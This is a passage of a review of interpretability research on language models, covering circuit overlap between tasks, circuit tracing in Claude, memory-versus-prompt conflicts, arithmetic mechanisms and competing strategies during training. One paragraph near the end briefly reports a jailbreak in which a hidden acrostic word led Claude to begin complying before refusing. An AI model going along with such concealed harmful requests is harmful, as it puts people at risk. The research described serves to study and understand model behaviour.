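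Kisako and colleagues also tried to make a language task and an arithmetic task as similar as possible. In the arithmetic task, the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. In the language task, it had to answer a question about the structure of a short sentence. The circuit for one task could not do the other, so there was no clear sign of a shared mechanism for structure, even between similar tasks.

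This agrees with the evidence from patients who can calculate without grammar, but it may have a different explanation. The circuits for calculation couldn't fully do the task of finding the first step either. Perhaps the models combine memorised results with rules of thumb, rather than calculating step by step as people are taught to.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models mostly held at different circuit sizes. In Llama, however, a large circuit for spelling out expressions could also do arithmetic reasonably well. In Qwen, trimming the circuits to the size each task needed made the separation clearer. Results for school-style word problems are hard to interpret because the models solved only 11% to 37% of them.

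### Whole circuits for grammar and knowledge

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found much less evidence of a distinct part for language. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement and plurals of made-up words, with five that use language for something else, such as naming a capital city or remembering which box holds an apple.

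Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and blocks of neurons, where a block is all the neurons in one layer. For each task they kept the most important connections until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the full model's performance. They calculated this as

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the altered prompt) / (full model's score − score on the altered prompt)

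Suppose the full model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" is 0.8 after "keys" and −0.7 after "key". The researchers run the model on "keys" but give every connection outside the circuit the activity it had on "key". If the difference is then 0.575, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.575 + 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.85. Ablation can show that a model needs certain components, and this test adds that the circuit's components are nearly enough to reproduce the full model's result.

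The median overlap was 15% between circuits for two tasks about form, and 11% between circuits for a task about form and a task about use. If the models had a single language network like the one in the human brain, the circuits for tasks about form should have overlapped much more.

Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between different tasks about form and 0.14 between different tasks about use, but between the two groups it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The five tasks about form also clustered together, apart from the rest. However, a typical circuit recovered only a small part of the performance on another task in its own group, so these results fall far short of showing a single language part that the model reuses across tasks.

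Overlap and faithfulness can give different results because some connections matter far more than others. Two circuits of 1,000 connections each might share only ten, but those ten might carry most of the signal. Kisako and colleagues also warn that low overlap does not necessarily mean independence. Neither does low faithfulness, since two circuits might share nearly all their connections and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks one connection that the other's task requires.

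These results differ from those of Han and colleagues partly because the two studies compared parts of different sizes. Every block of neurons appeared in every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found, and connections between these blocks made up most of what all the circuits shared. This overlap could be a general-purpose backbone, but it could also hide specialised neurons, because two tasks that use different neurons in the same block count as sharing that block. Han and colleagues, however, scored neurons but not attention heads, so tasks that look separate in their analysis may still use the same heads to move information.

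The choice of tasks probably matters as well. Three of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used are versions of one grammar problem, choosing a singular or plural noun after a word like "this" or "these". Their similarity raises the average overlap among the language tasks. The five tasks about form that Hanna and colleagues used are more varied.

### Brain localisers applied to models

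*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied to language models the localiser that brain-imaging studies use to find language areas, with 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words. The selected units were individual values in each layer's output, not the neurons inside the layer.

Removing a chosen 1% of units badly damaged language ability in all ten models tested, while removing as many random units had little effect. After the chosen units were removed, Mistral-7B completed "The quick brown fox" with "foolfoolfoolfool" instead of its usual "jumps over the lazy dog". These units also responded more to English sentences than to equations or computer code.

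The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. Units chosen with a localiser for difficult tasks specifically affected reasoning in only three of the ten models, and units chosen with a localiser for thinking about other minds did so in only four.

Hanna and colleagues object that even the language result may not show a language network. Some units in these models are up to 20 times more active than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to find these units, and setting them to zero can wreck the whole model. A random sample of units is a poor control because it will contain few of the unusually active ones. The model would produce much the same gibberish whether the researchers had removed a language part or something that every ability needs. The selected units are more active for sentences than for equations, which is some evidence of specialisation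 but not of what the units do.

This objection applies less to Han and colleagues, who chose neurons by their estimated effect on an answer and then showed that the models could still do other kinds of task after those neurons were ablated. They also used larger models that were better at reasoning. Either difference could explain why they found specialised neurons for reasoning when AlKhamissi and colleagues often did not.

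### Overlap before any training

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) found that tasks shared neurons in a network before it was trained, so this early sharing could not have come from the model learning to solve the tasks in similar ways. They trained a 410-million-parameter network from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step, starting when all its weights were still random.

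At that point, two nearly identical grammar tasks already shared 15.3% of their top neurons. Both involve choosing a noun after a word like "that" or "those", but one uses regular plurals such as "boys" and the other irregular ones such as "axes". The overlap was about 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline of 4.2%. They took that baseline from pairs that included a third version of the task, which puts an adjective between the two words, as in "these bad dishes".

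The probable reason is that the method measures activity at the last word before the answer. In the regular and irregular tasks, that word is "that" or "those", and changing the same word in the same place tends to change the same neurons, even in a random network. In the third version, the last word is an adjective that stays the same. This may not be the full explanation, because Li and Li report that inserting a random word did not have the same effect as inserting an adjective, and they leave the mechanism open.

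Training then increased the overlap in two sudden jumps. It stayed between 13% and 16% for 17 steps, rose by about 7 points at the next step, and rose by 15 points around step 80, to between 53% and 61%. A second run also had two jumps, at slightly different times. The size of the overlap was much more stable than the set of neurons in it. The two tasks shared about 2,300 neurons at some point during the first 85 steps. Of these, 165 were shared at both step 24 and step 80, while more than 1,100 entered or left the shared set at least three times.

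Li and Li also looked for signs that the two successful tasks were crowding out the version with an adjective. Their neurons received gradients more than twice as large in total, but the weights of those neurons did not change correspondingly more. This is weak evidence for competition, because the larger gradients might reflect how often each construction appears in the training text.

The physical tasks showed no comparable grouping. They overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains, apart from a brief burst early in training. The network also wasn't learning to do these tasks, which fits Han and colleagues' suggestion that the groups depend on ability.

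This preprint covers one small network, two training runs and mainly one grammatical construction. It cannot show that the four domains exist before training. It also has no bearing on the ablation results, because an untrained model has no abilities for ablation to remove. It does show that some overlap between similar tasks comes from the prompts and the network's design. Han and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that this explains all their results, but GPT-2 is a trained model with a different design. A better control would be to run all 46 tasks on untrained copies of their six models and subtract any overlap that appears.

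### Specialised is not the same as encapsulated

These experiments provide evidence that large language models have parts specialised for different functions. The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning, and weaker for social reasoning. In every domain, the boundaries become less distinct as researchers include less influential neurons.

None of the experiments tests whether the parts are encapsulated. An ablation shows which tasks depend on a group of neurons, but not what information those neurons can use. The design of a transformer does little to restrict that information. As Hanna and colleagues explain, each component receives the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so information from any earlier component can in principle reach it. Training might still produce neurons that ignore most of this information.

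Researchers could test for encapsulation much as they do with the Müller-Lyer illusion. They could tell a model that iron floats in a particular story, confirm that it has registered this, and then ask what happens when someone drops an iron chain into a pool. If the neurons for physical reasoning still pushed the answer towards "sinks" while the rest of the model represented the new rule, that would be evidence of encapsulation. If their activity changed to fit the story, they would be specialised but open to information from the rest of the model.

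Near-decomposability also remains untested. Two tasks can use different neurons that constantly influence each other, and lists of each task's top neurons would not show this influence.

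## Competing computations behind a single answer

Researchers study how the parts of a language model influence one another by tracing the computation behind a single answer, from the prompt to the word the model produces. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Tracing one answer

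Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them take part in several unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to replace them with features that are easier to label:

1. Train a substitute for the model's neurons. The one for Claude has 30 million features, but only a small fraction are active at any point in a text.
2. Run the model on one prompt, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from that of the real neurons.
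3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. This is its activity times the weight of the link between them.
4. Discard the features and links that matter least, and group features with related meanings.
5. Suppress or boost a group of features in the original model, and see whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The method copies the attention patterns from the original run and holds them fixed, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. It also doesn't explain the corrections that make the substitute's output match the model's exactly. Without them, the best substitute for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as that model only half the time, on a test that excluded easy words. Even with the corrections, the substitute may still work differently from the model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying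 results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected their published cases from those successes.

The method may even create some of the parallel paths it finds. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a direct link from Dallas to Austin. The first route is well supported, because Claude answered "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones. The direct link is less certain. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in a toy network with known wiring, this kind of substitute can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The evidence that this also happens in real language models is preliminary. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions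 by researchers from several organisations, but replications that use the same method would share any error built into it.

### Two paths to 95

Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One uses approximate numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer, so the first path can be rough, and neither path has to carry a digit.

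When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The diagram for that conversation showed the same two paths as before.

The two paths cooperate, because "near 92" and "ends in 5" are compatible and strengthening one path doesn't weaken the other's support for 95. On its own, each path would also support some wrong answers, such as 92 for the "near 92" path and 85 for the "ends in 5" path. Lindsey and colleagues call the paths modular because they handle different aspects of the sum and work fairly independently.

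The features can also be active outside explicit sums. The one for adding 6 and 9 was active in an academic citation, where Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. Volume 1 had appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

One group of features can also support two incompatible answers. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push Claude to answer "9", but they also supply the 9 that it needs to reach 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, favour the second use. So we can't infer how many answers are competing from the number of feature groups.

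### Declining to answer

Claude says "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, because it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks Claude something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for familiar names inhibit it. In the Batkin case, sports-related features still pushed Claude towards naming a sport, but the push towards an apology was stronger.

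The processes compete here because Claude can't begin its answer with both an apology and a sport. When the researchers boosted the features for known names and answers in the Batkin prompt, Claude named sports apparently at random, including chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for known names and answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" group even though Claude couldn't reliably name one of his papers. Suppressing the features for known names and answers eventually made Claude decline.

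In this account, recognising a name inhibits declining, but not the reverse. The mechanism is therefore more like a switch with a default position than the two-unit choice model, in which each unit inhibits the other. The account is also only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their natural strength to get clear effects, and boosting the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

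### What a model remembers against what it reads

The answer a model learned in training may also conflict with the one in its prompt. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact from training would produce "Apple", while copying from the prompt would produce "Google". GPT-2 favoured the copied answer in 96% of 10,000 cases, and Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, did so in about 70%.

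Two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads provided most of the resistance to copying, more by lowering the score of "Google" than by raising that of "Apple". When a language model turns scores into probabilities, a word that scores d higher than another is e^d times as likely. If "Google" has a score of 15 and "Apple" has 14, "Google" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Apple". If a head then lowers the score of "Google" by 2, "Apple" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "Google", although its own score hasn't changed. When the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the remembered answer won in 50% of cases instead of 4%.

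*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results but found that they depended heavily on the prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2's first choice was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so in many cases memory was probably too weak to compete much. Many product names, such as "Microsoft Office 2007", also gave the answer away. When the prompt ended with a question instead of repeating the sentence, the share of remembered answers rose from 5% to 49.8%.

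With the two heads boosted as well, the model gave the false answer to only 175 of these 4,329 question prompts, but to more than 1,300 it now gave an answer that was neither the remembered nor the false one. Weakening one competing process therefore does not necessarily make the model give the other's answer.

In the newer model Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found the same conflict but no small set of heads that determined the outcome. Switching off the strongest copying head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured memory, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the outcome depends on more heads in this model or their method missed the important ones.

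In the most extensive recent test, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. On average, the models gave the remembered capital 30% of the time. The figure was 58% for countries' official languages and 7% for the founders of companies. The 7% partly reflects missing knowledge, because the smaller models often didn't know the founder. Larger models relied on memory more. For capitals, the correlation between model size and remembered answers was 0.48.

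Other changes had large and inconsistent effects. Training Ministral-3 to follow instructions raised the rate of remembered capitals by 41 points, while training it for reasoning lowered the rate by 14. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by up to 39 points in the Ministral-3 family. In Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the rate of remembered answers by up to 95 points (the paper's abstract gives 80).

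So these models have no fixed balance between memory and prompt. The balance also depends on the amount and quality of the text, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). In one study it reviews, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time when a passage contained the wrong name. In another, models followed fluent counter-evidence 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, the share of remembered answers fell below 3.6%. Later models also appear susceptible. In a test the paper cites, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible false claim.

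### Rules of thumb or an addition module?

Claude's two paths for adding 36 and 59 might be two of many tricks, or parts of a single well-organised mechanism. There is evidence for both in the Llama models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a list of tricks, which they call a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and found that about 200 neurons in each of its middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough for most of its arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. In 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raises the scores of numbers between 140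 and 160, the only number raised by all three is 158, the correct answer.

Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on sums that didn't fit the rule. The remaining accuracy is what we would expect if several rules support each answer. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

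Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses an addition module in layer 18 for sums and for questions about days and months (*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, 2026). To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

The module represents each number as a set of positions on circles. On a circle of period P, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/P, so numbers that differ by P share a position. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. The total is 504°, or 144° after a full turn, which is the position of 4. The module does this on several circles at once:

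| Period of the circle | Position of 8 | Position of 6 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, compared with 36° on the circle of period 10, so a small error on the larger circle could turn 14 into 13 or 15. Goodfire thinks the smaller circles, which might otherwise seem unnecessary, may correct such errors, though it treats this as an open question. If so, the method resembles Claude's, because the circle of period 100 gives the approximate sum and the circle of period 10 gives the last digit.

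The two accounts conflict less than their names suggest. Llama3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related, so the choice of model alone can't explain why the accounts differ. They also describe the models at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 follows a rule of thumb in one account and belongs to the circle of period 10 in the other. Goodfire also sorts individual neurons by the circle they work with. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular codes play a part and object only to treating them as the whole mechanism.

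They may be right about that. A neuron that used only the circle of period 100 and responded to results from 150 to 180 should also respond to results from 50 to 80, because these have the same positions on the circle. Nikankin and colleagues describe their example neuron as responding to only one range. They also studied all four arithmetic operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, so an account of addition may not extend to division.

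The remaining disagreement is over whether the rules are a loose collection or parts of one reusable mechanism. The model uses them for months as well as sums, which favours the second view, but only weakly, because a loose collection could be reused too. Goodfire, which calls its own account incomplete, changed the model's answers by moving the positions on the circles, but it enlarged the circles to many times their natural size to do so. The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer. It doesn't show how much they normally do so or whether the module works independently of the rest of the network. In either account, the partial results mostly cooperate.

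### Is the mixture peculiar to machines?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that a single model can contain memorised phrases, rough rules and compact general procedures, so we should ask which of these produces a given answer rather than whether the model as a whole understands or merely imitates. This fits the cases above, and it matters in practice because a correct answer is less reassuring if it came from a shortcut.

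They also write that models differ from people in their "parallel exploitation of heterogeneous mechanisms". This is probably a difference of degree, because people also do different things in parallel. They read a word and register its ink colour at the same time, and someone checking a shop bill may both estimate the total and look at the last digit. Models may run many more such processes at once, but the tracing studies don't compare them with people on this point.

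### Can a single pass settle?

A language model produces each word, or piece of a word, in a forward pass, which is one run through its layers from first to last. Ortu and colleagues write the step at layer l as

xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where x is the running total of activity, a is what the attention heads add and m is what the neurons add. The final total is therefore the starting value plus one contribution from the heads and one from the neurons in every layer. No layer runs twice. The total stops changing because there are no more layers, just as a shop's takings stop rising at closing time. A Hopfield network, by contrast, keeps updating the same units until none of them changes.

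So we can't infer an equilibrium from the existence of several paths, even competing ones. But each layer responds to the running total of the earlier layers' outputs, and some layers counteract it. Two attention heads in GPT-2 respond to "Google" by lowering its score. Claude has features in its late layers that lower the score of the word it is about to choose, such as "Austin". A deep network could in principle use such corrections to imitate a few dozen steps of settling into an equilibrium.

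If it did, the changes should become smaller towards the end, and later layers should undo a small disturbance in the middle. There is some evidence against the first prediction. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the remembered and false answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Dotsinski and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B, about half of each answer's final score came from the last layer alone. But reading scores from the activity of intermediate layers can be unreliable, and both scores could rise while the difference between them stayed the same. Disturbing the middle layers would be a better test.

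Generating a longer text is different because each new word becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a first outcome may not last. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which a user hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused in the next sentence. They found competing circuits for complying and refusing.

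A choice can also shape the words that lead up to it. When Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". This is more direct evidence of two simultaneous plans than the averaged recordings from Cisek's monkeys, though the researchers found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined. The result doesn't show that the plans inhibit each other, because suppressing "rabbit" would have the same effect if the plans developed independently and the stronger one won.

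The loop can get stuck in a stable but useless state, as it did when the damaged Mistral-7B kept repeating "fool". To look for a more useful attractor, researchers could make a model begin its written working with different first steps, some of them wrong, and see whether it still reaches the same answer. They would also have to check that the model was using its written working, since Claude's account of carrying the 1 suggests that it may not be.

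## Competition between strategies during training

Two strategies can compete over a single answer, as memory and copying do when a prompt contradicts a known fact. They can also compete over the course of training. Once one strategy gets most answers right, little error is left for gradient descent to reduce, so training hardly improves the other.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explain this with a simplified network that mixes the predictions of two circuits, A and B:

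probability of the correct answer = g × A + (1 − g) × B

Here A and B are the probabilities that each circuit gives the correct answer, and g is how much the network relies on A. The error is minus the logarithm of the combined probability, so the gradient reaching circuit B is proportional to (1 − g) divided by that probability. If A is 0.4, B is 0.2 and g is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.3 and the factor is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. If A then improves to 0.9 and g rises to 0.9, the factor falls to 0.1/0.83, or about 0.12. Circuit B's accuracy hasn't changed, but its gradient is now about a fourteenth of what it was.

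Training also raises g whenever A predicts better than B, so a small early lead tends to grow. A circuit that would eventually have predicted better may never form because it learns too slowly.

### Two ways to label a character

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied two strategies in a transformer small enough to analyze in detail. It had two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers.

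Each training sequence showed the network two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character to label. The third was always the same character as one of the first two, though not necessarily the same drawing. There were 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and every character kept its label throughout training.

The network could therefore find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label. This is in-context learning, in which a model uses examples in its input without any change to its weights. Or it could remember the label from earlier training. Both strategies give the right answer on the training data, so the researchers built test sequences that separate them:

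| Test sequence | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The labels are replaced with 0 and 1 | In-context learning, since memory is useless |
| Neither the character nor its label appears earlier | Memory alone |
| The right label appears, but next to the wrong character | Memory, possibly helped by seeing the label |
| The two characters have each other's labels | Which strategy dominates |

In-context learning appeared first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies and gradually shifted from in-context learning toward relying on remembered labels. By the end, it always gave the remembered label when the two labels were swapped.

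The winning strategy relied on both memory and context, a hybrid that Singh and colleagues call "context-constrained in-weights learning". The network had learned which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only to pick a label that was already in the sequence. When the right label appeared beside the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label in the sequence 98.7% of the time. It did barely better than chance when the right label was missing.

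### Rivals that share a layer

For in-context learning, heads in the first layer carry information about each character to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer then find the label whose character matches the new one and copy it. In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads make each position attend to itself, so a label no longer carries information about the character before it. The second-layer heads still find a match and copy a label. Singh and colleagues think the first layer now turns each label into something like a typical image of its character, though they could not verify this directly.

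They tested the division of labour between layers by exchanging layers between stages of the same training run. When they replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with its final trained version, the behaviour hardly changed, even in versions that relied on in-context learning. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the shift between strategies stopped at that point. The two strategies competed for the first layer and shared the second.

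Sharing also helped in-context learning appear. The researchers trained a new network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, a task that only in-context learning could solve, and the network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly when it started with the second layer from the original run.

That layer might have kept traces of in-context learning from earlier in its training. So the researchers also trained a network only on sequences with the right label beside the wrong character, which in-context learning cannot solve. Second layers from this network still made in-context learning possible, but only if they were taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. Once the hybrid had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even when the researchers switched to the original training data.

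Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". As the hybrid slowly forms, it supplies half of the circuit that in-context learning needs, but once complete, it displaces in-context learning. This makes the simple test for competition, removing one process to see whether the other strengthens, unreliable here, because removing the hybrid early in training would have hindered in-context learning.

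### A model small enough to calculate

Singh and colleagues reproduced these dynamics with four vectors. With single numbers in place of the vectors, and 1 as the target for each, their error function becomes

error = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α × a²d²

where a belongs to in-context learning, d belongs to the hybrid, and both use b and c. The two strategies' errors are multiplied because the network needs only one of them to work. The number μ is the error that remains even when in-context learning works perfectly, and α is the penalty for having both strategies at once.

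If b and c have already reached 1, and μ and α are both 0.1, the possible outcomes are:

| Strategies present | a | d | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the full simulation, *d* is a vector of 160 numbers and *a* has only 20, so *d* takes longer to learn. In-context learning quickly removes most of the error, but the remaining 0.1 still produces a small gradient for the hybrid. The hybrid slowly grows, and the penalty then pushes *a* back to 0.

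If μ is 0, in-context learning removes all the error and leaves no gradient for d, so in-context learning, the faster strategy, lasts. To test this in the transformer, the researchers had to remove whatever made in-context learning slightly worse. They suspected that matching two different drawings was harder than matching a drawing to a fixed label, so they used identical drawings of the character in the examples and the question. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with neurons, although it had only partly faded there on the original data.

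The rise and fall of in-context learning only weakly supports the four-vector model, because Singh and colleagues designed the model to reproduce it. The experiment with identical drawings is better evidence, because its result could easily have contradicted the model.

### Grokking

Grokking is an older example that runs in the opposite direction. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later starts to get the new ones right. This often happens with small arithmetic tasks, such as addition on a clock face.

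In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one under weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training. A network learns to memorise quickly, but needs larger weights for each extra example. A general rule takes longer to learn, but the weights it needs don't grow with the number of examples. If memorising needed 1 unit of weight per example and the rule needed 500 in total, weight decay would favour memorising for 300 examples and the rule for 2,000. They correctly predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of examples.

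The same year, William Merrill and colleagues studied a network trained to judge whether certain positions in a string contained an odd number of ones. A large group of neurons controlled its answers at first, and a much smaller group took over when the network began to generalise.

Tanishq Kumar and colleagues showed in 2023 that grokking can happen without weight decay, when a network at first barely changes its internal features and only later learns useful ones. In 2025, Lucas Prieto and colleagues found that, without weight decay, rounding errors can stop a network from grokking, and that preventing these errors lets it generalise. So competition that favours strategies with smaller weights is one explanation of grokking, but it doesn't account for every case.

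In Singh and colleagues' network, the strategy that relied on memory developed later and became dominant. Neither memorising nor generalising always prevails. In each case, a quickly learned strategy gives way to one that the training objective favours in the long run.

### Which strategy wins

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) mapped how the outcome varies with the amount of data and training. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and they trained each network on between 4 and 2,048 chains.

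A network can predict the next state by working out which familiar chain probably produced the sequence and using that chain's probabilities (retrieval), or by estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself (inference). Either method can count single states or pairs of neighbouring states. In "sun, rain, sun, rain, sun", sun makes up three of the five states, but the pairs show that rain has always followed sun.

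These choices give four algorithms. With few chains, the networks ended up using retrieval, and with many they used inference from pairs. With an intermediate number, they started with retrieval, moved to inference and then slowly returned to retrieval. Retrieval works better on familiar chains but worse on new ones, so the networks' ability to handle new chains rose and then fell.

Park and colleagues reproduced a network's predictions almost exactly with a weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions. The weights they fitted on familiar chains also predicted how well the network would do on new ones. This is good evidence about the network's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate circuit for each algorithm.

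A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared. A larger network can memorise more chains, and apparently does so sooner, which leaves less time for inference to develop.

Gibson and colleagues used the same task to trace the circuits and find out what sets the boundaries. In their networks, there were two:

| Number of chains | What the network learns |
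|---|---|
| Below about 94 | It memorises the chains and never learns to infer from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It infers from pairs, then gradually memorises |
| Above about 7,000 | It infers from pairs and seems to continue indefinitely |

The lower boundary depends on whether a network learns inference from pairs before it memorises the chains. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the time needed to learn inference from pairs hardly changes. The researchers trained 64 networks, each with different random starting weights, on 94 chains. Each either learned inference early or failed to learn it within 50,000 steps.

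They also changed how quickly the network learned each strategy. Slowing the learning of the inference circuit, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled the number of chains at the boundary. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised the number tenfold. If the boundary had depended only on which strategy was better in the end, slowing one of them should not have moved it.

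The upper boundary probably reflects how much the network can store. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can prove that a network will never memorise. The time before memorisation took over grew steeply with the number of chains, and the researchers calculated the number at which it would become infinite. Another method gave about 5,000.

Inference from pairs and the memorising circuit that replaces it both use the first attention layer to look at the previous state. In the second layer, inference looks for earlier occurrences of the current state, while the memorising circuit averages over the whole sequence to identify the chain. In Singh and colleagues' network, the competing circuits instead shared the second layer and differed in the first. Sharing seems to be common in these small networks, but which part the circuits share depends on the task.

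### The outcome as a rational trade-off

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why the strategies appear in this order. They compared the network to a reasoner who initially prefers simple explanations but accepts a complicated one if enough evidence supports it. Memorising predicts the training data better than generalising, but it is more complicated because it requires a record of every training task rather than a single procedure.

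In their model, a network's prediction is a weighted average of what the two strategies predict. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (complexity penalty for memorising)

N is the amount of training, and γ and α are fitted numbers that set how quickly evidence accumulates. A third fitted number sets how heavily complexity counts. The researchers estimated each strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary file compressors and taking the smallest result.

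Suppose α is 0.5, γ times the loss advantage is 0.2, and the complexity penalty is 20. The strategies have equal weight after 10,000 steps, because 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. The change is fairly abrupt, with the weight on memorising rising from about 11% after 8,000 steps to 87% after 12,000. If more varied data doubles the penalty to 40, the crossover moves to 40,000 steps, so generalising keeps the larger weight for four times as long.

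Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, fitting straight-line relationships, and classifying items. The model matched the transformers' predictions closely, explaining 97% of the variance on average in the straight-line task. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, although it did not fit the last few crossovers well.

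That is impressive for three fitted numbers, but it doesn't mean that the network weighs evidence against complexity, because gradient descent could produce the same pattern without that calculation. The model also covers only tasks with two main strategies, and the researchers tested its predictions only on sequences from the training tasks.

Gibson and colleagues' results suggest another limit. A formula that contains only loss, complexity and training time predicts one outcome for each dataset, but near 94 chains, networks trained on the same data went in opposite directions. The trade-off may describe the average outcome or the eventual result of training, while competition between circuits determines what a particular network learns first.

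### Balance, victory or merger

In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the advantage of memorising keeps growing with training, while the penalty stays fixed. A mixture of the two strategies is therefore a temporary stage rather than an equilibrium, unless both predict the training data equally well. In Singh and colleagues' network, in-context learning and the hybrid also coexisted for millions of sequences before the hybrid replaced in-context learning. The result was partly a merger, because the hybrid still used the second layer that the two had shared and still depended on the labels in the sequence.

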